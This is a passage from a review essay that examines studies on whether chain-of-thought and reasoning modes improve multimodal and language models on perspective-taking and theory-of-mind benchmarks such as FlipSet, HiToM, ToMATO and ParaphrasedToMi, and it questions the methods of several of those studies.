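In a follow-up with 24 of the models, Wang and colleagues tried to separate the skills involved. The models scored 90.4% on what the paper calls theory of mind, which here means only recognising that the monkey's view differs from the camera's. They scored 26.1% when they had to rotate the string with no monkey involved, and 10.3% on the full task. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have both skills but can't combine them. This seems too generous to the average model, since 26.1% is barely above chance and suggests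 that most of these models can't rotate the string at all. The conclusion fits a model like Qwen2.5-VL-72B better, since it scored 100% on recognising the different view and 50.5% on rotation, but only 33.9% on the full task.

The scoring also doesn't match the scene the paper describes. The card stands upright and the monkey faces its back, so it would see blank paper, or a mirror image if the card were transparent. The "correct" answers are those for a card lying flat between two viewers. This matters for letters, because a q turned by 180 degrees is a b, but its mirror image is a p. One model, DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat, reasoned that from the opposite side "the letter 'q' will look like a 'p'", and FlipSet counted this as an error. The monkey wouldn't see "81" on either reading, but if the question is confusing, a model may well repeat the only string shown.

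Wang and colleagues also state that chain-of-thought prompting often makes the egocentric bias worse. FlipSet provides little support for this. They quote reasoning from three older open models, none of them a reasoning model in the sense used here, and do not report scores with and without chain-of-thought prompting. One example does show how written reasoning can go wrong. Asked to turn "nod" upside down, OpenFlamingo-9B converted each letter correctly but did not reverse their order, so it answered "uop" instead of "pou".

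### Switching reasoning on and off

Several newer studies compare vision models with and without reasoning, but they use broad spatial benchmarks that only partly test perspective taking. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) ran 17 models on 13 such benchmarks and found that asking for a chain of thought lowered accuracy by about 3% on average. The difference was tiny for stronger models. GPT-5 scored 69.0% with the chain-of-thought prompt and 69.7% without it, while GPT-4o scored 65.6% with it and 65.1% without.

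Four of the benchmarks include questions about whose point of view applies. On these, the reasoning model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had mixed results:

| Benchmark | With chain of thought | Without |
|---|---|---|
| SAT-Real | 74.0% | 70.3% |
| MindCube | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| VSR | 82.8% | 84.2% |
| OmniSpatial | 40.9% | 45.7% |

Kancheti and colleagues changed only the prompt, so the reasoning models GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking may have reasoned internally in both conditions. For these models, comparing prompts is a weaker test than switching the reasoning off.

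One of their other experiments suggests how reasoning can hurt. They replaced every picture with a plain grey image and added the option "cannot determine from the image". Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a chat model, chose that option 76% of the time when it answered directly, but only 43% with a chain of thought. ViGoRL, a reasoning model built on it, described a cave entrance below some trees in a picture that showed neither. Reasoning that starts from an invented scene would not help on a perspective task, even if the later steps were careful.

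Results from studies that compare thinking and non-thinking modes range from no consistent benefit to a clear gain. *VIEW2SPACE* (2026), which requires models to combine several views of a scene, found no consistent improvement from thinking, and the reasoning traces were often long and repetitive. In *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), thinking raised the scores of nine models by an average of 3.9 points when they had to combine information across video frames, but lowered them by 1.0 point on questions about the current view. The largest gain is in *SpatialTree* (2025), where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.1 with thinking and 41.4 without, but on the orientation questions it scored slightly lower with thinking (47.9) than without (48.5).

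The closest evidence on perspective taking itself comes from *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024), which used the CoreCognition benchmark to compare open reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on twelve abilities. The reasoning models did worse on perspective taking (P = 0.0037), with no significant difference on ten of the other eleven abilities.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, later ran larger commercial models on the same benchmark, with quite different results. On the perspective-taking questions, where guessing yields 40%, six open chat models scored between 23% and 32%, GPT-5 scored 80%, and people scored 92%. But GPT-5 and the chat models differ in more than reasoning, and adding reasoning to small open models had not helped. GPT-5 also fell further behind people on the perspective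 questions of another benchmark, STARE, where it scored 45% and people scored 98%.

Cai and colleagues did vary GPT-5's reasoning effort, though on 118 puzzles about rotating, folding and moving shapes. Accuracy rose from 48% at the minimal setting, which used no reasoning tokens, to 57% at medium. It fell to 53% at high effort because 28 answers ran out of time or space and counted as wrong. Reasoning seems to help GPT-5 somewhat with spatial puzzles, but these puzzles don't involve another person's view. Improving perspective taking may require a different kind of training, such as training with the orientation tokens that Leonard (2026) added to a model in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*.

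## Classic theory-of-mind tests, altered and reworded

Written stories require no vision or mental rotation, so they test more directly whether reasoning helps a model keep track of what someone knows. Because models have probably seen the best-known stories in training, researchers also test them on altered versions.

### Ullman's popcorn bag

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, did this with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that predates reasoning models. Michal Kosinski had concluded that the best models of the time passed such tests about as well as nine-year-olds. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of", which is correct. Ullman then gave Sam a reason to ignore the label:

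| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to Mark himself thinking the cat was still in the basket. Trivial changes to the prompt could also change its answers. With the transparent bag, it gave "popcorn" a higher probability than "chocolate" (58% to 36%) when the sentence to complete was about what Sam loves eating, but a stray double space in the prompt reversed the order.

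Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine answers 100 problems like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers rather than mastering 99% of multiplication.

### A retest with reasoning models

Ullman's stories are now public and may also have entered training data, so de Haan (2025) wrote new ones on the same pattern for his bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *The Impact of Reasoning on LLM performance in ToM tasks*. He and his supervisors, Peter van der Putten and Max van Duijn, published the results in a January 2026 paper. The earlier examples of Ama's seat and Jake's shoebox come from that paper.

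The models were GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1, xAI's Grok 3 mini, and Claude with thinking on and off. The thesis identifies the last model only as "Claude", so the results apply to some version available by August 2025. An answer earned 2 points if it and the reasoning were both right, 1 point if the reasoning came close or the model changed its answer when asked to explain, and 0 if the reasoning was wrong. De Haan divided the scores by two, so they run from 0 to 1.

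Three older tests came first. The Sally-Anne test is the Maxi story with other characters and objects. The Strange Stories involve lies, jokes, sarcasm and double bluffs, and the Imposing Memory test asks yes-or-no questions about who thinks what in a tangled social situation, along with questions about plain facts. Averaged over the categories in each test, Claude's scores were:

| Test | Thinking on | Thinking off |
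|---|---|---|
| Sally-Anne, first and second order | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strange Stories | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Imposing Memory | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| New altered stories | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The Sally-Anne stories are too easy to show any benefit from reasoning. Only Grok 3 mini made a mistake, merging the knowledge of two characters in a second-order story. On the Imposing Memory test, part of the drop in Claude's score with thinking off came from the factual questions, so better reading may explain some of the gain from thinking.

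The gap is largest on the altered stories, but there are only seven, with two questions each. With thinking off, Claude received half marks instead of full marks on six of the 14 questions, spread across four stories, and scored higher on none. If thinking made no difference, all four stories would still differ in the same direction one time in eight. Among the other reasoning models, GPT-5 averaged 0.68, and R1 and Grok 3 mini averaged 0.64.

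The procedure may also have affected the gap. De Haan asked "Why?" only of models whose reasoning he could not read well enough, so Claude with thinking on was never asked. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and writes the "nike shoes" label himself. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained Nike shoes, but it reversed its answer when asked "Why?" and earned 1 point. A model could also lose a point by abandoning a correct answer, so the follow-up may have raised or lowered the score with thinking off.

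### The flower on the suitcase

No model, with or without reasoning, earned any credit on the story de Haan labels 2B, in which a flower is in plain view. Lin moves Adu's flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is at school, and de Haan asked where Adu will look for it when he returns and where he thinks it is. The models answered "the chest" instead of "the suitcase", wrongly attributing a false belief to Adu. In a similar story, Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag into an aquarium, and only GPT-5 earned any credit, with half marks on both questions.

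De Haan suggests that these stories are easy only for someone who can picture the scene. A person imagines the room and immediately notices the flower, whereas a model has to infer from the text that the flower is visible.

The other results support part of this explanation. The story about a see-through shoebox states that you can see what is inside, and Claude with thinking on, GPT-5 and R1 all got full marks on it. The models therefore seem able to use the fact that something is visible when the text states it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also describes research that traced many errors of this kind to models' limited understanding of the world rather than to an inability to represent beliefs.

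The missing step may not require a picture. A model could simply write "Things on top of a suitcase are visible from the door" in its reasoning trace. In its reasoning summary, Claude treated the story as a classic false-belief task and never asked what Adu could see. This looks more like a mistake in what Wagner and colleagues describe as the first step, deciding whether and how to apply theory of mind.

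The story's wording is also partly responsible for the errors. In Ullman's version, John "looks around the room" before the question, and GPT-3.5 still chose the old place. De Haan left that sentence out but kept the statement that the owner "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away". A careful human reader might take the question to be about where Adu heads before he notices anything, and de Haan didn't test any people. Adding that Adu sees the suitcase as he walks in would remove the ambiguity. If models then still answered "the chest", they would be following the pattern of the standard test rather than the facts of the story.

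### Characters who know the truth

A failure to picture the room can't explain overattributed false beliefs in stories where the character already knows where the object is. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, found many such errors among reasoning models. They used four benchmarks:

- ParaphrasedToMi rewords an older collection of stories about moved objects. The 600 questions cover both false and true beliefs.
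- BigToM has short stories about what a person wants, believes and does. Kim and colleagues found faulty items in it and kept 249 on which human annotators agreed.
- FANToM, the conversation benchmark mentioned earlier, gives a model credit for a conversation only if the model answers every question about it correctly.
- MMToM-QA describes someone searching a home and asks what they believe and what they are looking for. The experiment used 200 questions from its text version.

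The table shows the percentage correct for some of the models. "Prompted" means chain-of-thought prompting.

| Model | ParaphrasedToMi, false belief | ParaphrasedToMi, true belief | BigToM | FANToM | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 98.0 | 11.1 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 76.0 | 58.0 | 98.0 | 40.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5 | 70.0 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 66.5 | 62.5 | 92.4 | 11.3 | 47.0 |
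| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 99.2 | 28.3 | 76.5 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 98.8 | 37.9 | 76.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 95.2 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 97.2 | 1.9 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 96.8 | 37.9 | 49.0 |

BigToM is too easy to show differences between these models. On MMToM-QA, o1 clearly beats both versions of GPT-4o, but R1 does worse than either. On FANToM, GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting scores higher than R1 and than o1 at either effort level, while o3-mini gets almost nothing right. Kim and colleagues conclude that training on mathematics and programming does not carry over to social reasoning. That is a reasonable interpretation of the FANToM results, but o1's lead on MMToM-QA is an exception.

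On ParaphrasedToMi, GPT-4o mostly errs on false beliefs when it answers directly, as we would expect from a model that answers from its own knowledge. Chain-of-thought prompting raises its false-belief score by 37.5 points and lowers its true-belief score by 22.5. Both sets of scores come from the same model, so differences in training can't explain the change. o1 shows the same pattern more strongly, with nearly perfect scores on false beliefs and less than 50% on true ones.

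Reasoning therefore made the models somewhat more accurate here, but also more likely to treat a character as mistaken. If every wrong answer named the object's other location, GPT-4o treated the character as mistaken in 29% of all questions when it answered directly and in 59% with chain-of-thought prompting, while its average accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 67.0%. For o1 at high effort, the share was 74%. A perfect model would treat the character as mistaken in 50% of questions, since half involve a false belief. On a test made up only of Maxi stories, this shift would have looked like a large improvement in theory of mind.

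### Writing down what the character perceives

Kim and colleagues also devised a method, thought-tracing, that makes a model ask what the character perceived, the question that Claude skipped in the flower story. It needs no extra training and works through the story one event at a time:

1. The model separates what the character does from everything else in the story, and writes down what the character perceives.
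2. It proposes four hypotheses about what the character is thinking, each with a weight of one quarter.
3. After each event, it updates every hypothesis to take account of what the character has just perceived.
4. When the character acts, the model rates how likely that action would be under each hypothesis, on a six-step scale from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The ratings, scaled to add up to 1, become the new weights.
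5. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the program draws four new ones from the old set in proportion to their weights, so weak ones tend to disappear. If the hypotheses have become too similar, the model paraphrases them.
6. The model summarises the weighted hypotheses and inserts the summaries into the story.

For example, ratings of 90%, 50%, 50% and 10% would become weights of 0.45, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.05. The effective sample size, the usual measure of how evenly the weight is spread, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 3 out of a possible 4, so most of the hypotheses still carry substantial weight. This follows the Bayesian idea that an action is evidence for the beliefs that would make it likely. Finally, the model answers the benchmark question using the annotated story.

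With thought-tracing, GPT-4o scored 84.5% on false beliefs and 67.5% on true ones. It averaged 76.0%, above the 73.0% for o1 at high effort, and used much less text. Llama 3.3 fell from 47% to 44% on MMToM-QA, although Kim and colleagues state that the method improves every model on every benchmark. Some odd errors remained. For example, when a person kept passing an object while searching, the models tended to guess that the person wanted that object, although someone who sees a thing repeatedly and keeps searching is probably looking for something else.

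Removing the method's notes on what the character perceived lowered GPT-4o's score by 16.2 points on ParaphrasedToMi and 17.0 on FANToM. Removing the weights lowered it by 4.2 points on ParaphrasedToMi and had no effect on FANToM. Kim and colleagues infer that language models tend not to work out what a character perceives unless something makes them. That habit would be enough to produce the answer "the chest" in the flower story, without a mental picture.

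### Longer reasoning and accuracy

Raising the reasoning-effort setting improved scores on some theory-of-mind benchmarks but not others. For o1, high effort beat low effort by about 5 points on ParaphrasedToMi and 10 on FANToM, but not on BigToM or MMToM-QA. (The paper's text lists FANToM among the benchmarks where low effort did best, which contradicts its table.) For o3-mini, more effort raised the MMToM-QA score from 55.0% to 71.5%, but left the ParaphrasedToMi average at 64%.

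o3-mini's average did not change from low to high effort because it gained 37 points on false beliefs and lost 37 on true ones. On the same assumption about wrong answers as before, it treated characters as mistaken in about half of the questions at low effort and about 86% at high effort. o1's true-belief score instead rose from 37% to 49% with more effort. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that the later models o3 and o4-mini lost accuracy with more effort.

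Kim and colleagues also compared the lengths of right and wrong answers, which is weaker evidence than changing the effort setting. On ParaphrasedToMi, the reasoning models wrote significantly more when they were wrong, and R1 averaged 9.7 separate lines of thought in wrong answers and 6.2 in right ones. On MMToM-QA, R1's averages were close (6.8 and 6.5), and some models wrote more when they were right. A long trace is therefore not a reliable sign of either careful reasoning or confusion.

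### The effect of the word "thinks"

The wording of the question may explain some of the models' readiness to see false beliefs. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 open-weight models on 192 versions of twelve stories. In one, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study, either with or without Ed seeing her do it. The text then ends with "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the". The model's answer is whichever location it considers more probable as the next word. The versions also vary the order in which the two places appear, so a model can't succeed by always choosing the last one mentioned.

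The results for OLMo 2 13B, an open model, at the end of its initial training on text show how much the wording can matter:

| | "goes to get" | "thinks" |
|---|---|---|
| Character missed the move | 54% | 94% |
| Character watched the move | 90% | 19% |

With "thinks", the model answers most false-belief questions correctly and most true-belief questions incorrectly. Memorisation can't explain this, because the researchers searched OLMo's training data and did not find the stories there. They attribute the pattern to how people use the word. Someone who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" often doubts that Bo went, since otherwise "knows" would be more natural. A model trained on a lot of such text may learn that "thinks" signals a mistaken belief.

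They tested this in the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B by measuring how its internal activity differed between the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions of eleven stories, then adding or subtracting that difference while the model processed the twelfth. Adding it to "goes to get" questions made the model more accurate when the character had missed the move and less accurate when the character had watched. Subtracting it had the opposite effects. This is good evidence that the association drives the answers in that model. The association doesn't explain the flower story, where the models also failed when the question was where Adu "will look".

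Ordinary instruction training made the models somewhat less dependent on the wording, while reasoning training made them more dependent on it. The reasoning versions did better overall than the models they started from, but worse on true-belief questions and on false-belief questions that didn't use the word "thinks". The estimates are imprecise, and only two model families, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, included reasoning versions.

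None of these models wrote a reasoning trace, because the experiment only compared the probabilities of two words. It therefore measures how reasoning training affects a model when it doesn't reason, which switching reasoning on and off can't measure. The essay *When “Thinking” Makes AI Less Intelligent* cites the study as a reason to doubt that asking models to reason step by step would help. The study doesn't test that, because the "thinking" in the essay's title refers to a word in the test question rather than to a model's reasoning mode.

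### Greater robustness or a new ability

De Haan interprets the benefits of reasoning as greater robustness, meaning that a reasoning model more reliably finds answers the underlying model could already reach. This idea comes from the reinforcement learning research mentioned earlier. It fits Claude's behaviour with thinking off, since Claude corrected its answer about Jake's shoebox when simply asked "Why?" It also fits the pattern across tests, since thinking made no difference on the straightforward Strange Stories and made the most difference on stories designed to mislead.

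The third piece of evidence is the benchmark scores of Kim and colleagues. De Haan points out that reasoning models have their largest lead on FANToM, where a model gets no credit for a conversation if it makes a single mistake. This scoring magnifies small differences in consistency. If a conversation had ten independent questions, a model that got 90% of them right would complete only 35% of conversations without a mistake, while one that got 97% right would complete 74%.

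However, de Haan's version of the table leaves out the chat models with chain-of-thought prompting. When they are included, GPT-4o has one of the highest FANToM scores, and most of the lead disappears. The reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini also scored lower on FANToM than GPT-4o did without chain-of-thought prompting. De Haan notes that such smaller models score low but doesn't explain why.

"Robustness" also overstates the ParaphrasedToMi results. A more robust model should do better whether the character's belief is true or false, but o1 did better than GPT-4o on false beliefs and far worse on true ones. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that reasoning versions were more sensitive to a change of verb. Kim and colleagues report that their reasoning models scored significantly lower without extra instructions about the answer format. The claim of robustness seems best supported for Claude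 on de Haan's own stories, but that sample is very small.

A more basic objection is that a single score per question may not distinguish the two accounts. Suppose a model solves a story in 30% of attempts without reasoning and in 90% with it. Reasoning could be making the model more reliable at using an ability it always had, or giving it a dependable method it lacked, and both accounts predict the same scores.

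De Haan suggests that it could help to let the underlying model attempt each question many times. If it never reaches an answer that the reasoning model finds regularly, that would point to a new ability. If it occasionally reaches the right answer, robustness is the better description. The test has to use open questions or grade the explanations, because a model that guesses between two possible answers will be right at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. DeepSeek would be a suitable case, since the base model behind V3 and R1 is openly available.

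Comparing models' answers to the stories of Kouwenhoven and colleagues with reasoning on and off could provide another test. If reasoning makes models more robust, it should narrow the gaps in scores between the "thinks" and "goes to get" wordings, and between stories where the character watched the move and stories where the character missed it. If reasoning raised only the false-belief scores, the models would have become more likely to assume that characters don't know about the move, without getting better at working out what they know.

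## Higher-order belief stories and the effect of longer reasoning

A model has to keep track of more to answer a question about what Ann thinks Ben thinks than a question about one character's belief, so a reasoning trace should help more with the first kind. Wagner and colleagues drew their HiToM questions from stories with nested beliefs like these. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues tested reasoning models on the same benchmark, and several did worse than their chat counterparts.

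The study compared OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini with GPT-4o, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3. It also compared thinking on and off within the same weights for two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B.

### A HiToM story, order by order

A program writes the HiToM stories, so they can be a little odd. In one, five people enter a bathroom where a green pepper is in a blue suitcase:

1. Sophia moves the pepper to the blue bottle and leaves.
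2. Jacob waits a minute and leaves.
3. Lily moves the pepper to the green pantry and leaves.
4. Lucas waits a minute and leaves.
5. Alexander moves the pepper back to the blue suitcase and leaves.

| Order | Question | Right answer | Egocentric answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Where is the pepper really? | blue suitcase | none |
| First | Where does Lily think the pepper is? | green pantry | blue suitcase |
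| Second | Where does Sophia think Lily thinks the pepper is? | blue bottle | blue suitcase |

Lily left before Alexander moved the pepper, so she thinks it is still in the green pantry, where she put it. Sophia left even earlier. The pepper was in the bottle when she last saw Lily, and she knows of no later move. A model that answers "green pantry" to the second-order question has given Lily's belief instead of what Sophia thinks Lily believes.

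In a story this simple, a question of any order can be answered by finding which of the named characters left first and giving the pepper's location at that moment. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes the stories less predictable by letting characters lie to each other after they leave the room. The prompt includes the rule that a character trusts only speakers who left later than that character did. If Alexander claimed that the pepper was in a red bottle, the other four would believe him, though he would still think it was in the suitcase. Nobody would believe the same claim from Sophia.

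Chain-of-thought prompting hardly helped the models of 2023. GPT-4 scored 58.1% without it and 59.9% with it. GPT-4 also tended to stop at first-order beliefs. Its first-order and second-order answers matched 72% of the time, although the correct answers matched only 31% of the time.

### The other two benchmarks

*ToMATO* (2025) tests models on characters' beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge in conversations. Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues had language models play two characters and write down their private thoughts as they talked. Each question is about what a character was thinking at one point. The right answer is the thought recorded at that point, and the three wrong options are the same character's thoughts from other points.

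ToMBench covers a similar range of mental states with short stories about everyday situations. In one story, a manager who has just read an employee's review form nods to him as he walks past. The answer choices for why the manager nods include a simple greeting and a hint that the employee's evaluation is good.

### Scores of the chat and reasoning models

| Model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
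| GPT-4o | 0.607 | 0.822 | 0.797 |
| o4-mini | 0.547 | 0.792 | 0.803 |
| o3 | 0.747 | 0.817 | 0.818 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.694 | 0.782 | 0.763 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.549 | 0.749 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 0.558 | 0.705 | 0.674 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 0.481 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 0.586 | 0.732 | 0.754 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 0.680 | 0.714 | 0.775 |

The reasoning models score higher than the chat models in every pairing on ToMBench and lower in every pairing on ToMATO, although GPT-4o and o3 are nearly tied on ToMATO. On HiToM, neither group leads consistently, even in comparisons that use the same weights. Thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 8 points and raised Qwen3-32B's by 9.

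The chat models' HiToM scores seem to be averages over two prompts, one asking for a direct answer and one for a chain of thought. Gong and colleagues report that V3 scored 0.665 with the direct prompt and 0.723 with the chain-of-thought prompt, which average to exactly the 0.694 in the table. Qwen3-32B with thinking off scored 0.525 and 0.647, so prompting it for a chain of thought produced most of the improvement that its thinking mode did.

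Breaking HiToM down by order shows where the reasoning models fall behind:

| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.692 | 0.571 | 0.408 | 0.383 |
| o3 | 0.912 | 0.733 | 0.625 | 0.467 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.633 | 0.608 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.762 | 0.508 | 0.292 | 0.196 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 0.667 | 0.529 | 0.379 | 0.367 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 0.679 | 0.421 | 0.246 | 0.208 |
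| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 0.629 | 0.546 | 0.379 | 0.404 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 0.775 | 0.600 | 0.579 | 0.446 |

Every reasoning model beats its chat counterpart on first-order questions. R1 leads V3 by 11 points on these questions but trails it by 41 points on fourth-order ones. V3's fourth-order score seems reliable. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated 600 new fourth-order questions with the HiToM program, and V3 answered 58.7% of them correctly with chain-of-thought prompting.

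The reasoning models also lead in every pairing on ToMBench's questions about beliefs, where R1 scored 0.902 and V3 0.812. Turning on thinking raised Qwen3-8B's score on these questions from 0.656 to 0.833 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.846 to 0.872. Results were mixed on questions about knowledge, where R1 beat V3 by 11 points but thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.555 to 0.479.

With thinking on, Qwen3-8B's ToMATO score fell mostly on second-order questions. Its score on belief questions stayed at 0.72 at first order but fell from 0.595 to 0.493 at second order. Its score on intention questions fell by 6 points at first order and 14 at second order.

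### More effort and longer traces

Gong and colleagues also varied OpenAI's effort setting. On HiToM, o3 scored 0.838 at low effort and 0.693 at high effort, while the setting made little difference on ToMATO and ToMBench. The questions stayed the same, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. Still, o3 did better than GPT-4o by 23 points at low effort and 9 at high. Too much reasoning may have lowered o3's score, but these results give no reason to think it would have done better with none.

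The Qwen models have no such setting, so the researchers limited how long they could think. When a trace reached the limit, a program inserted the marker that ends the thinking, and the model had to answer. With a limit of 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), Qwen3-8B scored 0.706 on HiToM, compared with 0.481 without a limit and 0.558 with thinking off. The best limit for Qwen3-32B was 2,000 tokens on HiToM and 1,000 on ToMATO, where the limit raised its score from 0.714 to 0.728.

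The lengths of R1's answers suggest the same. On HiToM, its wrong answers cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, while its right answers are mostly much shorter. Gong and colleagues call this a collapse of slow thinking. But R1's long wrong answers came mostly from higher-order questions, so question difficulty could explain the pattern.

They recommend matching the amount of reasoning to the question, partly because the two modes of Qwen3-32B succeeded on different questions. Of 240 fourth-order questions, both modes got 58 right, only the thinking mode got another 49, and only the non-thinking mode got another 39. But these counts don't show that thinking suits some questions and not others. If each mode's successes had been spread over the questions at random, we would expect exactly one mode to be right on about 118 of them, more than the actual 88.

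### The effect of answer options

HiToM offers 15 options for each question. When Gong and colleagues removed the options and let the models name the place themselves, R1's score rose from 0.549 to 0.691, about the same as V3's score with options. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.481 to 0.629 with thinking on, but fell from 0.557 to 0.510 with thinking off.

The researchers call the problem option matching. In one trace with options, the model jumped from one candidate to another and looked for a reason to accept each. Without options, it went through the story in order and deduced the answer. The options certainly add distractions, since 12 of the 15 for the pepper story are containers that don't appear in the story.

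A long list of options can also hurt models that write no reasoning. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option without writing out its reasoning. In one experiment, each option combined an answer with a reason for it. When the list grew from 8 pairs to 16, the chat model GPT-3.5 lost 13.9 points and Jev fell from 81.0% to 76.4%, although the right pair was always available. More than half of Jev's loss came from invalid probabilities, a problem GPT-3.5 did not have.

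The wording of answer options can matter even more than the number of options. Chung and colleagues took questions that Jev had previously answered correctly and attached to each answer a reason that supported a different one. Jev's accuracy on these questions fell from 96.4% to 25.3%. Answer options can therefore mislead a model even without a long reasoning trace, though a trace may give the model more opportunities to reason its way to a wrong answer.

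### Slow-to-Fast and Think-to-Match

Gong and colleagues devised two remedies for open models. The first, Slow-to-Fast, limits how often a model reconsiders. Reasoning models often write "wait" before they recheck a step or change their approach, so a program counts the word:

1. The model thinks as usual until it has written "wait" twice.
2. When it is about to write "wait" a third time, the program inserts a preset sentence that prompts for an immediate answer.
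3. The model answers.

The second remedy, Think-to-Match, also keeps the options out of sight during the reasoning:

1. The model sees the story and the question without the options.
2. When it is about to write its third "wait" or finish thinking, the program inserts the options and a request to choose.
3. The model chooses the option that best fits its conclusion.

These are the scores before and after Slow-to-Fast. The last three models are smaller open models that learned to reason from R1's outputs.

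| Model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.481 → 0.557 | 0.648 → 0.700 | 0.729 → 0.731 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.680 → 0.682 | 0.714 → 0.724 | 0.775 → 0.777 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.353 → 0.397 | 0.490 → 0.505 | 0.559 → 0.560 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.571 → 0.701 | 0.706 → 0.708 | 0.773 → 0.769 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.396 → 0.451 | 0.586 → 0.578 | 0.655 → 0.626 |

On HiToM and ToMATO, Slow-to-Fast only brought Qwen3-8B back to about its score with thinking off. The fixed limit of 1,500 tokens worked far better on HiToM (0.706), which counts against the argument that the stopping point should adapt to each question.

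Think-to-Match improved the results on HiToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, whose questions can have many reasonable answers. In one ToMATO conversation, Liam presses his friend Ethan to admit what is bothering him, and the model has to identify how Liam feels. Before seeing the answer options, Qwen decided that Liam felt concerned. But "concerned" fits two of the options, one describing worry mixed with frustration and the other describing anxiety about raising a sensitive topic. In such cases, the model needs the options to know which distinction matters.

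### Answers that may have been cut off

A limit on output length may be a simpler explanation for much of the apparent collapse. Gong and colleagues capped the output at 2,048 tokens for every model that allowed it. English text has a little over four characters per token, so the cap comes at roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters, which is where R1's wrong answers cluster. A model still reasoning at that point would have been cut off before it answered, and the question would have counted as wrong.

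This explanation is an inference, since the paper doesn't report how many answers were cut off. Its March 2026 version still lists the cap and doesn't rule the problem out. One caption describes the Qwen models' normal scores as having no token limit. That would count against the explanation if there was no cap at all, but it may only mean that the researchers didn't limit the thinking.

Several of the other results are consistent with the effect of a cap. Ending Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens ensured that it answered before reaching the cap, and Qwen3-32B did best on HiToM with a limit of 2,000 tokens, just below the cap. If the cap also counted o3's hidden reasoning, as OpenAI's output limit normally does, o3 would have run out of tokens more often at high effort. A similar problem lowered GPT-5's score at high effort on the shape puzzles described earlier. Removing the options could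 have helped R1 just by shortening its reasoning traces.

R1's fourth-order score is also suspiciously low. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, a model with only half a billion parameters answered 24% of fourth-order questions correctly before any extra training, while R1 scored 0.196. The two tests used different prompts, but R1 is unlikely to reason worse than such a small model, and missing answers would explain its low score. However, Slow-to-Fast barely changed Qwen3-32B's HiToM score, so either few of that model's answers were cut off or its long traces rarely contained three uses of "wait".

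Some of the findings would hold even if the cap caused many errors. The cap could only have lowered the reasoning models' scores, so their gains on ToMBench's belief questions and o3's lead over GPT-4o on HiToM are real and may be understated. Chat models write much shorter answers, so the cap probably had little effect on the benefit they got from chain-of-thought prompting. On ToMATO, reasoning still shows no advantage in the same-weights comparisons, because Qwen3-32B scored 0.728 with its best limit and 0.732 with thinking off.

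The drop in o3's score at higher reasoning effort, the fourth-order gap between R1 and V3, and the link between long reasoning traces and errors are much less certain. Rerunning the same questions with a cap of, say, 32,000 tokens and counting the unfinished answers would show how much of each effect remains.

### Errors in the answer key

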